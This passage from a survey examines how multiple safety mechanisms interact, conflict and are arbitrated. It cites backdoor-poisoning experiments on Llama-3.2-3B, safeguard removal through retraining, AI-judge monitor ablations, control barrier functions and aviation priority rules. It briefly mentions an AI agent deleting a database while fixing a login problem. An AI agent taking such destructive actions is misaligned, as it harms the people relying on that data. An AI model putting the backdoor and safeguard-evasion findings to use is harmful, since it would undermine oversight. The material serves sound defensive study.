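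The face model showed no such jump, so this could be an artefact. It could also be a mistake in the table, where two different sets have identical results for the clothing pictures. Either way, there were too few tests to show how often pairwise checks miss a conflict. A developer who needs three defences should measure all three together.

### When the amount matters

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for this kind of measurement. The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness, and can show how a defence against one affects the others.

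In their most informative experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, to classify short texts. They planted a backdoor in some of the 67,349 training texts and measured how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer. They then repeated the training with differential privacy, which was not designed to stop backdoors.

| Texts with the backdoor | No defence | Looser privacy setting | Stricter privacy setting |
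|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Differential privacy almost eliminated the smallest of these backdoors but did practically nothing against the largest. It limits the influence of each record, but thousands of records pushing the model in the same direction still have a large combined effect. A test with only one of these amounts would have been misleading. The looser setting reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, and the stricter one by up to 7.6.

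These results may also apply to watermarks, since many of them are backdoors. A watermark would probably not survive private training if it appeared in only a few dozen texts, but it might if it appeared in several thousand. Waheed and colleagues did not test this.

The library was also used to test whether adversarial training makes it easier to infer people's race or sex from a model's outputs, which the 2023 framework had left open. The accuracy of such inferences rose by only about 2 percentage points on census records, and the results were inconsistent on photographs of faces. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the size and direction of such effects depend so much on the data, model and settings that developers need to measure them directly. However, the library cannot yet test two training-time defences together, so it does not fill the gap left by Def\Con's tests.

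### The order of changes to a language model

Developers also change language models after the main training. Editing corrects a fact, unlearning removes unwanted knowledge, and compression reduces the memory and computation needed to run the model by deleting weights or storing them less precisely. Compression alters the same weights as the defences do, although it is not a defence itself.

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) tested 417 combinations of such changes, mainly on Llama-3 8B, and applied each pair in both orders. The table gives edit scores calculated from their results, where 1 means every edit worked.

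| How the edit was made | Combined with | Better order | Worse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trainable add-on (LoRA) | GPTQ compression | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Small trainable add-on (LoRA) | AWQ compression | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Further training | Gradient difference unlearning | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Further training | RMU unlearning | 1.00 | 0.99 |

GPTQ and AWQ both stored the weights in 4 bits instead of 16, but one badly damaged the edits and the other hardly affected them. The two unlearning methods differed just as much. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on unwanted text while preserving its answers on other text, while RMU disrupts the model's internal representation of the unwanted topic. Knowing only that a model has undergone "compression" or "unlearning" is therefore little help in predicting whether its edits still work.

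No single order was best. Edits generally survived better when made before GPTQ but after AWQ. Unlearning usually worked better before compression. With one pair of methods, the model answered 28% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly in the better order, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the worse order, it answered about 50% correctly, so it still had much of that knowledge.

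A test of general ability can miss this kind of damage. For one pair of editing and compression methods, reversing the order changed the edit score by 0.24 but did not change the score on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. A developer who compresses a model after testing its safety should therefore repeat the safety tests on the compressed version. The study's models are small by current standards. Most of the patterns also held for two other models of similar size, but those for editing and compression varied.

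### Filtered data and later safety training

Some defences complement each other. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied models whose weights anyone can download, which lets users remove the models' protections by retraining them. Existing defences against this usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining.

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as the comparison models, whose defences were added at a later stage. The filtering caused no measurable loss of unrelated abilities.

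But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, a form of later safety training, helps prevent this by training the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity, which makes the material hard to use. The two defences cover different weaknesses, and O'Brien and colleagues found them complementary. Applying Def\Con's questions would lead to the same conclusion, because the defences act at different stages and filtering does not rely on any weakness that circuit breaking removes.

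Although the defences were compatible, none that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with dangerous information in the prompt.

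## How can conflicts be found before release and settled during operation?

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "system failures" for accidents in which every component works correctly. Their examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes involving MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. They think engineers often cause such failures by drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Engineers therefore have to analyse and test the mechanisms together to find conflicts, and decide in advance what the system will do about the conflicts they miss.

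### Every safety measure is a possible hazard

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to analyse their safety measures. The standards body BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971* describes the procedure. The manufacturer verifies that each measure is in place and effective, then estimates the remaining risk again. It must also check that the measures do not introduce new risks or affect existing ones. If the remaining risk is too high and further measures are not practicable, the manufacturer can argue that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If the benefits do not outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

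Suppose the maker of an AI image reader adds an alarm for scans that look different from the training data. The alarm creates a new risk, because flagged scans wait longer for a diagnosis. It may also increase an existing risk, if radiologists start to look less carefully at scans that did not trigger it. Checking only for new hazards would reveal the delay but not the loss of attention. Any remedy for either problem also needs to be checked for both new and increased risks.

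In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying ISO 14971 to devices that use machine learning. The guidance adds no requirements to the standard and excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is less specific. Its fourth paragraph, as the European Commission reproduces it, requires risk management measures to give "due consideration to the effects and possible interaction" of the Act's requirements when a provider applies them together, but the article prescribes no method for finding such interactions. The text refers to requirements, such as record-keeping and cybersecurity, and not directly to individual mechanisms. For example, detailed logs help a provider reconstruct an accident, but they also give an intruder more personal data to steal.

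The next paragraph of Article 9 may matter more because it requires both the remaining risk from each hazard and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. A provider therefore cannot rely on assessing the mechanisms one by one.

### Who may command what, and when

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in the way the parts of a system control each other. The *STPA Handbook*, which Nancy Leveson wrote with John Thomas, has analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who can give which commands, and who gets what feedback. For every command, they ask when it would be dangerous in any of four ways:

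- Nobody gives the command.
- Somebody gives it.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The answers depend on context. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes are dangerous if they come on during a normal takeoff, and equally dangerous if they fail to come on after landing.

Asking what happens when a command is missing can expose hazards in a protection that looks purely beneficial. Airliners have thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust forwards to slow the aircraft on the runway. Deploying them in the air could be catastrophic, so software blocks them until the aircraft has landed. *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), a set of slides, describes an Airbus A320 whose software did not recognise a landing in unusual conditions. The software relied on the load on each main landing gear leg and the speed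 of the wheels. The pilots could not override it, and the reversers did not deploy until nine seconds after touchdown. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. A fault tree for reversers deploying in flight would show this software only as a protection.

STPA can also reveal conflicts between two controllers, which may be people or machines. The handbook describes a case where both control the same process and neither has authority over the other. This can be useful in an emergency because any of several operators can abort an operation without asking permission. But each may wrongly assume that another will act. A chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, though it can slow the response.

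*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) extends the analysis to combinations of commands. If two controllers can each give or withhold two commands, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations. With three controllers and three commands each, there are 2⁹ = 512, not counting differences in timing. The paper presents an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search.

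*Integration of Multiple Active Safety Systems using STPA* (Placke, Thomas and Suo, 2015) applies the approach to three ordinary car features: one that holds the brakes at a standstill, one that switches off an idling engine, and adaptive cruise control. The analysis identified potential conflicts that would have prevented safe operation, without having to examine every possible scenario. A similar diagram of Uber's test car would have shown that two systems could command the same brakes.

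For systems that use machine learning, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends including training, human oversight and regulation in the diagram. When analysts add a controller, they repeat the analysis on the changed diagram, much as ISO 14971 requires for medical devices. The method still depends on how complete the diagram is. For example, if the diagram omits the remote staff who can instruct a robotaxi, no list of combinations will include their commands.

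### Testing the whole set

The National Academies point out that engineers must verify machine learning by testing, because formal proofs do not scale to large neural networks. Engineers can look for conflicts and overlaps by running the whole set of mechanisms on the same cases, then repeating the run with one mechanism switched off at a time. Testing each mechanism alone would not reveal these problems. The table gives invented results for a software agent.

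| Switched off | Dangerous actions missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 |
| Rule list | 60 |
| First AI judge | 21 |
| Second AI judge | 21 |
| Approval prompts for routine actions | 14 |
| Both AI judges | 90 |

The rule list prevents 40 misses. Removing either judge alone adds few misses because the other catches most of the same failures, but removing both would more than quadruple the misses. The set works better without approval prompts for routine actions, perhaps because people then read the remaining prompts more carefully. Testing the prompts alone would not have shown this interference.

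For seven mechanisms, this method takes eight runs. Switching off every pair as well takes another 21, while testing every combination takes 128. Testing pairs is a reasonable compromise when the harm is serious, although it can miss conflicts among three mechanisms. Testers should also count false alarms in each run, since a mechanism that prevents few misses may be causing most of the delays.

Testers need to record which version of each model they tested. When Yang requested one AI judge, an older version produced the responses in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those batches, only the model name included in each response showed the substitution. Without it, Yang could have mistaken a change of model for a difference between test cases.

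Engineers can also make a shared resource fail on purpose. They list what each mechanism needs, such as power, a network connection or a remote operator, and look for anything that several of them share. Then they cut off that resource while the system is running, preferably in a simulator. For example, if an agent's rule list, AI judge and approval screen all use one cloud account, suspending that account shows whether the agent stops or carries on unprotected.

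The test should include slow or overloaded resources. A dead connection usually triggers a fallback, but a slow one may leave the system waiting indefinitely. For a robotaxi fleet like Waymo's, a useful test would simulate hundreds of cars requesting remote assistance at once.

### When no action is allowed

Some conflicts arise only in certain situations. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when it detects an obstacle 33 metres ahead. To stop in time, it must brake at 6 m/s² or more. A heavy lorry is close behind, so the rule against being hit from the rear permits at most 4 m/s². If the car cannot steer around the obstacle, no action satisfies both rules.

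About 0.8 seconds earlier, the obstacle was 50 metres away and braking at 4 m/s² would have been enough. The rules conflicted only because of the delay. A designer can therefore prevent some conflicts by making the system act before it reaches a state in which every action breaks a rule.

Control barrier functions put this into mathematics. A barrier function h(x) is positive when the system's state x is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The system may approach the edge, but it must slow down as it does so:

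rate of change of h ≥ −αh, where α is a positive constant.

For a delivery robot, h could be the distance to the kerb. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach the kerb at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, but at no more than 1 m/s when it is 2 metres away. As long as it meets the condition, it cannot cross the kerb.

For many machines, this condition becomes a linear inequality in the action u, such as the amount of braking. Each safety requirement i then has the form

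cᵢ(x) + dᵢ(x)·u ≥ 0.

A safety filter replaces the action proposed by an AI model or other controller with the closest action that satisfies every requirement, where each requirement is an inequality involving the action u. If no such action exists, the filter cannot return one. Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025), in *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, call the requirements compatible in a given state if at least one action satisfies them all. Compatibility can be tested by adding the inequalities together, each multiplied by a non-negative weight, so that the terms containing u cancel. The requirements are compatible only if the remaining sum is non-negative for every choice of weights that cancels those terms.

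In the car example, the inequalities are u − 6 ≥ 0 and 4 − u ≥ 0. Adding them removes u and leaves −2 ≥ 0, which is false. The two limits would have to move by a total of 2 m/s² before any action could satisfy both.

Cohen and colleagues note that most results in this field cover only one requirement at a time. They prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if the machine can control each quantity separately. But the proof assumes fixed limits and does not account for how hard the motors or brakes can work. The proof would not help the car, whose limits come from the obstacle and the approaching lorry.

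*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) does consider limits on what the machine can do. It covers requirements that restrict the same action, as both of the car's rules restrict braking. Some action satisfies every requirement whenever the highest minimum is no greater than the lowest maximum. Engineers can work out in advance which states meet this condition and certify a filter that keeps the system in those states. The results apply mainly to linear systems, which are much simpler than cars in traffic.

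Even a small region contains infinitely many states, so engineers cannot check each one. *From Vertices to Convex Hulls* (Mousavi, Tan and Ames, 2026) gives conditions under which checking the corners of a region is enough. In one version, the filter finds a safe action for any state inside the region by blending the actions that are safe at its corners.

All these guarantees require a mathematical model of the machine and an accurate estimate of its state. If the car's sensors miss the lorry, the filter will permit braking that causes a crash. Software agents usually have no such model, but their rules can conflict just as completely. A privacy rule may require an agent to delete a customer's file that an audit rule requires it to keep. Engineers can search written rules for pairs like this before release.

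### Ranking mechanisms, or choosing the most cautious

When mechanisms conflict during operation, the system needs an arbitration rule. Chu, Shedden and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening*, describe existing rules as "winner-takes-all" because they carry out one mechanism's action and discard the rest.

The simplest way to settle conflicts is fixed priority, in which designers or operators rank the mechanisms in advance. This is quick and easy to verify, but the ranking may be wrong for the situation. Chu and colleagues give the example of a drone carrying a donated organ to a hospital. Turbulence drains the battery, and a safety feature commands the drone to land while its route planner commands it to continue. The organ may expire and the patient may die if landing always has priority, but the drone may crash if delivery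 does.

Another rule is to choose the most restrictive action, such as the lowest speed or the strongest braking. It suits a train door, where it is easy to choose between preventing passengers from opening the door and opening it to free someone who is trapped. It fails when reducing one risk increases another, as when harder braking protects the car from the obstacle but exposes it to the lorry.

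The most restrictive rule can also block an action that has become necessary. *UMich Aero Lecture* describes a Tupolev Tu-204 that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because the touchdown was soft and the crosswind strong, the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers stayed shut. The pilots, believing the reversers had deployed, increased engine power to stop sooner, but this accelerated the aircraft.

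Stopping is a common choice of "most restrictive" action, but it is not always safe, as Waymo's stranded cars showed. A train on fire in a tunnel is usually safer continuing to a station where people can get out. A system can often do something between stopping and carrying on as normal. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead slow down and move closer, which may allow its vision system to recognise the object.

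### Voting and compromise

Voting works best when several components do the same task and make different mistakes. A system with three speed sensors can take a vote or use the middle reading, so one faulty sensor does little harm. But sensors with the same fault can outvote one that is right. In 2014, two of the three sensors measuring the angle of the airflow on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The flight computers relied on those readings and pushed the nose down.

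Yang's results show how many dangerous actions voting can miss when mistakes overlap. Two AI judges missed the same 5.2% of dangerous actions, so a majority vote among them and the rule list would have missed at least that many. Blocking an action whenever any of the three flagged it would have missed at most 1.3%, though with more false alarms.

Voting makes little sense when mechanisms protect against different hazards. Averaging the car's two limits gives braking of 5 m/s², which violates both. The car would hit the obstacle at about 8 m/s (29 km/h) and might also brake too hard for the lorry behind to stop in time. Designers can instead require a minimum number of conditions to hold, but only if the system can safely do without the rest. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats such rules mathematically.

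Chu, Eunsuk Kang and their colleagues propose temporarily relaxing one or more requirements. The drone normally has to land when its battery falls below 10%. Lowering that threshold to 5% could let it reach the hospital. If the drone flew more slowly, it would use less power and a threshold of 8% might be enough, but the delivery would arrive later.

To automate this, the system needs to measure by how much it meets or misses each requirement. If a drone has to stay above 5 metres and is flying at 10, its margin is 5 metres. If it dips to 3 metres, the margin is −2. Designers specify how far each limit may move, and can also let the system adjust the period over which a requirement applies. An optimisation program then searches for the smallest changes that make the requirements compatible. In simulations with four drone features, Chu and colleagues found that this resolved conflicts while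 the features still met the relaxed requirements.

This approach fails if the requirements can't be relaxed enough. If the drone needs a threshold of 4% and the designers allow no less than 5%, it still has to choose between landing and delivering. Some requirements are also hard to relax partially, such as a ban on sending a patient's records to a stranger.

The conflict may arise from the same event that the safety margin was meant to cover. The drone keeps 10% of its charge partly to cope with bad weather. Turbulence creates the conflict, and relaxing the threshold uses the reserve while the turbulence may still be draining the battery. The maximum relaxation must therefore be set for conditions during a conflict, which can be much worse than average.

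If none of the conflicting requirements can be relaxed, designers need to decide before release which violation would do the least harm. This includes collisions that braking can make less severe but no longer prevent, as in Uber's case.

### Conflicting commands in the cockpit

Airliners rely heavily on a fixed order of priority. Within a few seconds, a crew may get warnings about a stall, windshear (a sudden change in the wind), the ground and another aircraft. The first three take precedence over commands from the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. This order makes sense because a stalled aircraft cannot carry out an avoidance manoeuvre, and an aircraft descending towards a mountain will hit it unless someone acts, while two aircraft on converging paths may still miss each other.

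TCAS gives no avoidance commands within about 1,000 feet of the ground or while a ground-proximity warning is active. This keeps some conflicting commands from reaching the crew, so pilots do not have to apply the whole order of priority from memory.

A mechanism with high authority can still be wrong. MCAS lowered the 737 MAX's nose when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. A priority rule therefore needs reliable evidence that the high-priority hazard is real, and a way for people to intervene if it isn't.

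The cockpit order also did not settle what to do when TCAS and an air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The *STPA Handbook* explains that pilots generally have to obey controllers but may disobey when safety requires it. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. About 43 seconds before they would have met, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

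The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The controller was working alone and could not see the TCAS commands, so he repeated his instruction to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

Either command alone would probably have prevented the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev would have passed well below it. German investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

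International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise, unless that would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports a TCAS command, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. It makes sense to give TCAS priority because it coordinates the two aircraft's manoeuvres directly. But a priority rule has to be the same for everyone involved, because it is dangerous for one crew to follow TCAS while the other follows a controller.

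Kopeikin and colleagues' diagram of ACAS X, a newer collision avoidance system, includes the air traffic controllers, both crews and the connection between the two aircraft's equipment. A list of command combinations drawn from such a diagram would include a controller ordering a descent while the equipment orders a climb, which an analysis limited to one cockpit could easily leave out.

Automatic avoidance makes arbitration harder because pilots may have no time to choose between commands. Since 2014, many American F-16 fighters have had a system that takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers' first priority was to avoid harm from the system itself, their second was not to impede the pilot, and preventing crashes came after both. The system therefore intervenes very late, after a pilot aware of the danger would normally have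 acted.

The US Air Force has also worked on combining this with a system that avoids other aircraft. Suppose two fighters are flying close together towards a ridge. If one pulls up, it could hit the other, and if it turns away, it could hit the ridge. If ground avoidance always had priority, it might cause a mid-air collision even though a climbing turn would have avoided both hazards. A combined system can look for manoeuvres that avoid both, and use the priority order only if there are none.

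The two aircraft also have to exchange their planned maneuvers. If one transmits that it will turn left and its ground avoidance then makes it pull up instead, the other may already be moving into its path. The system should therefore check an escape route against the terrain before transmitting it.

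## Which mechanisms work against hazards that nobody listed?

A priority order like the one in the cockpit settles conflicts between protections, each of which engineers added for a hazard they knew about. An unforeseen hazard usually has no mechanism of its own. Whether an existing mechanism helps anyway depends on what the designers failed to foresee:

- **A new cause of a known harm.** Companies have long lost data to hardware faults, break-ins and careless staff. Until recently, hardly anyone planning backups had to consider an AI agent that deletes a database while trying to fix a login problem.
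- **A known cause under new conditions.** Waymo knew that dark traffic lights made its cars ask for help. The arrangement worked until the lights failed across much of a city at once.
- **A new harm.** The makers of a chatbot may plan for offensive answers and leaked data without considering that some users will come to depend on it for company. Bloomfield and Rushby warn of entirely new hazards here, because AI systems now do work that used to require human language and judgement. Their failures can therefore affect people's wellbeing and relationships as well as their physical safety.

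### Known and unknown scenarios

Carmakers have a standard for some of these surprises, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification has a gap or a component is not good enough for the situation. For example, a camera that works as designed might still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. The low sun is a triggering condition. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car-industry standards body ASAM, uses this term for features of a driving scenario that set off a possibly hazardous reaction.

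As the engineering software company Ansys explains, the standard sorts scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | Area 1 | Area 4 |
| **Unsafe** | Area 2 | Area 3 |

Developers search for unknown unsafe scenarios (area 3). Finding one makes it a known unsafe scenario (area 2), and developers then change the system so that the scenario becomes a known safe one (area 1). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a way to automate the search, in which software generates layouts with features such as clutter or narrow passages and runs them in a simulator. If the navigation software crosses a safety boundary, engineers receive the layout as a newly discovered unsafe scenario.

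No search can show that area 3 is empty. Developers therefore also have to demonstrate that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets criteria set beforehand, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). By a simple statistical rule, if test cars drive N kilometres without meeting a new hazardous scenario, the developer can be 95% confident that such scenarios occur less often than about 3/N per kilometre. Three million kilometres without one would support a claim of less than one per million kilometres.

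That claim holds only while later driving resembles the test driving. It would not have covered San Francisco's power cut if the test cars had never driven through a large one. The method is also weak against new harms, because a simulator flags only breaches of boundaries that someone has defined, and test drivers report only what they recognise as hazardous.

### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

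*Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) argues that calculated probabilities cannot determine how much protection a system needs. It borrows a distinction from decision theory, where "risk" has a narrower meaning than in the safety standards and covers only choices with known probabilities, such as a bet at roulette. Decision theory uses "uncertainty" for choices where the probabilities are unknown or only roughly known, such as choosing between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also includes cases where nobody knows what the possible outcomes are.

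Engineers mostly face uncertainty. They may know how often a familiar valve fails, but not how people will react to a new design. Hansson gives the example of drivers who drove faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes.

Two old engineering practices protect against both. One is the safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice the largest load that engineers expect. The extra strength compensates for heavier loads and weaker materials, which engineers can partly describe with probabilities. It also compensates for a mistaken theory of how the bridge might fail, unknown kinds of failure and human error in the design, which are hard to correct for in a calculation because they can make the calculation itself wrong.

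The other practice is to use several barriers. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in copper canisters, surround them with clay and bury them deep in rock. The full set of barriers is unnecessary by the usual standards of probabilistic analysis. But if the copper fails for a reason the analysis left out, the clay may still hold the waste.

Hansson's best-known example is the Titanic. Its hull had 16 compartments, and it could stay afloat with four flooded. People believed it was unsinkable, so it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board, and some 1,500 people died. Hansson then imagines a new ship with a convincing analysis that it will almost certainly never sink. Lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they are expected to save. He thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be disastrous.

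Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the analysis puts the probability of sinking at 1 in a billion per voyage. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysts overlooked something that raises the probability to 1 in 1,000. The overall probability is then

(0.999 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.001 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1 in a million.

This is about a thousand times the calculated figure, so the cost per life saved falls from $1 billion to about $1 million. Nearly all the danger now comes from the possibility of an oversight. Even a one-in-a-million chance of such an oversight would double the danger. Hansson would object that nobody can meaningfully estimate that chance, but the example shows that an extremely low calculated risk is believable only if the analysts are almost certain to have thought of everything.

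The obvious objection is that no budget covers every imaginable precaution, and the money could save lives elsewhere. Hansson replies that the calculation may be wrong, but this does not resolve the objection, because the same reasoning supports every precaution equally. The analysis might also be wrong about whether one set of lifeboats is enough, which would justify a second set, and then a rescue ship sailing alongside.

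The reply works better for comparing precautions. Lifeboats help after a collision, a fire or a flaw in the hull, because the only assumption behind them is that people may have to leave the ship. A stronger bow helps only in certain collisions. If both cost the same, the lifeboats are the better protection against an error in the analysis. The argument is strongest for disasters that nobody can repair. It is therefore a good reason not to remove the last general protection just because earlier ones are sufficient according to a calculation. But it does not determine how many lifeboats to buy, which Hansson leaves to the engineer's judgement.

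The distinction between risk and uncertainty also applies to machine learning. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 safety principles into four groups: inherently safe design, reserves, safe ways to fail, and procedures. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) applies these groups to trained models. Training normally minimises a model's average error on a set of examples. This reduces risk if later cases resemble the examples, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about whether they will.

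One kind of reserve is to train a model for the worst of several possible populations instead of the average. A developer of a medical image reader could define several mixes of patients and, for each mix, divide the model's error by the lowest error achievable there. Training would minimise the largest of these ratios. The model might do slightly worse at the original hospital but avoid a very bad result at another. However, this protects only against differences within the range the developer defined.

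### What designers must know in advance

Mechanisms can be ranked by how much foresight they require, as Hansson's lifeboats suggest.

| Mechanism | What designers must know | Surprises it covers | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned-word list | The specific fault | Almost none | The same fault appears in different words |
| Check on effects | The harm, and a signal that reveals it | New causes and many new conditions | The harm does not affect the signal, or does so too late |
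| Safety envelope | Which states or actions are safe, and how to return to them | New causes, some new conditions and some new harms | A false assumption puts the limits in the wrong place, or harm occurs inside them |
| Margin | The quantity that matters and its usual size | New causes and conditions that affect that quantity | The surprise is too large, or routine use consumes the margin |
| Spending limit | The largest acceptable loss | Any cause or condition, for harms that involve spending | The harm does not involve spending, or several agents have separate limits |
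| Containment | What the component needs to reach | All three, outside the permitted area | There is an overlooked way out, or the permitted access is enough to do harm |
| Undo | What to preserve, and for how long | All three, where the effect is reversible | The copies are within reach, too old or incomplete |

The rule list in Yang's study illustrates the top row because it missed over half of the dangerous actions in areas its rules were not written for. The wheel-speed check on the Cruise robotaxi illustrates the second row. It worked without detecting the woman under the car, but only after the car had dragged her. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a system can detect and correct errors only if its safety requirements are well defined. A check on effects is therefore little use against a harm that no requirement covers.

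An envelope allows only the actions on its list, so it blocks new ones without the system having to recognise that the situation is unfamiliar, which is a harder problem. A banned-word list lets new phrases through because it blocks only the phrases on it.

The drawback of mechanisms that require little foresight is that they tend to be blunt. Strict containment can stop an agent from doing half of its job, whereas a banned-word list hardly affects ordinary use. Specific mechanisms therefore make sense for the known hazards they handle well, and blunter ones for limiting the rest.

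### A monitor with a simple backup

Engineers often enforce a machine's envelope with the Simplex architecture. It has an AI model that normally controls the machine, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the backup does not have to do the same job as the model. If stopping is safe, a backup that can only stop the machine is enough.

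Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. In one, a neural network balances a pole upright on a motorised arm. It works as follows:

1. Engineers estimate from which states the backup can still bring the pole upright. A state x consists of two angles and their speeds, and the estimated region contains every state for which xᵀPx < 1. P is a matrix calculated for this pendulum and this backup.
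2. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor calculates xᵀPx. The result is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region.
3. If the state leaves the region, the backup takes over.
4. The network regains control only when the value falls below 0.1, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

These rules don't refer to the neural network, so they apply to any mistake it makes, whatever the cause. When someone pushed the pole hard, the network made it less stable, and the backup stabilized it.

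The rules depend on the pendulum. A much heavier pole could invalidate the estimate of which states are recoverable, although Nesti and colleagues varied the pendulum's parameters by 5% in simulation and found no state that the monitor would wrongly treat as recoverable. A very bad command could also carry the pole beyond recovery between two checks. A stricter monitor would predict the next state before allowing a command, but the researchers left this out because computing time was short and their estimate was cautious. The omission never caused a problem in their tests.

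The second system was a small rover driving along a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped it until a person confirmed it could continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In another test, they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the course.

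The attack also showed that the envelope's side protection partly relied on the network it was supposed to guard against. Nesti and colleagues had kept the zones at the rover's sides small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this safe because the network could not command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack raised that to 2 m/s, though the rover still got through.

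In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured how much such protection interferes with driving. They made a simulated car's driving model miss a stationary obstacle, either in the car's own lane or close beside it. A conventional lidar detector served as the monitor and could apply the brakes. In a second guarded version, the monitor also used the driving model's estimate of where the lanes were. Each version made ten runs per test.

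| Version | Hit the obstacle in its lane | Finished the route with the obstacle in its lane | Finished the route with the obstacle beside its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the monitor | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Monitor also uses lane positions | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The monitor prevented every collision, but without lane positions it usually stopped the car for an obstacle that was not in the way. In the test with the obstacle in the lane, each run ended when the car stopped, so the guarded versions could not drive around it. In another simulator, where the monitor could report the obstacle to the route planner, the car finished 29 of 39 runs.

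Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that using lane positions also gives up a little robustness for better performance. They allow the monitor to use an output of the driving model only if it is independent of the obstacle detection being checked, because otherwise a single fault could defeat both the detection and the monitor. They also assume that the lane positions are correct. If the positions are wrong, the monitor may treat an obstacle straight ahead as one in the next lane. At Cruise, a mislabelled lane edge contributed to the dragging accident.

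The guarantee against collisions also depends on physical limits. The lidar detector is certain to find an obstacle only if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where x is its distance from the sensor, and k and b depend on the sensor and software. With invented values of 0.02 for k and 0.1 metres for b, an obstacle must be at least 70 cm high for certain detection at 30 metres, but only 30 cm at 10 metres. Ignoring reaction time, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² can drive at up to 19 m/s and still stop for the 70 cm obstacle, but only at up to 11 m/s for the 30 cm one. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the smallest dangerous obstacle is.

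Bansal and colleagues also assume that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away, so their guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. The envelope protects against almost any fault in the driving model's obstacle detection, including faults nobody has imagined, but against far fewer unexpected events on the road.

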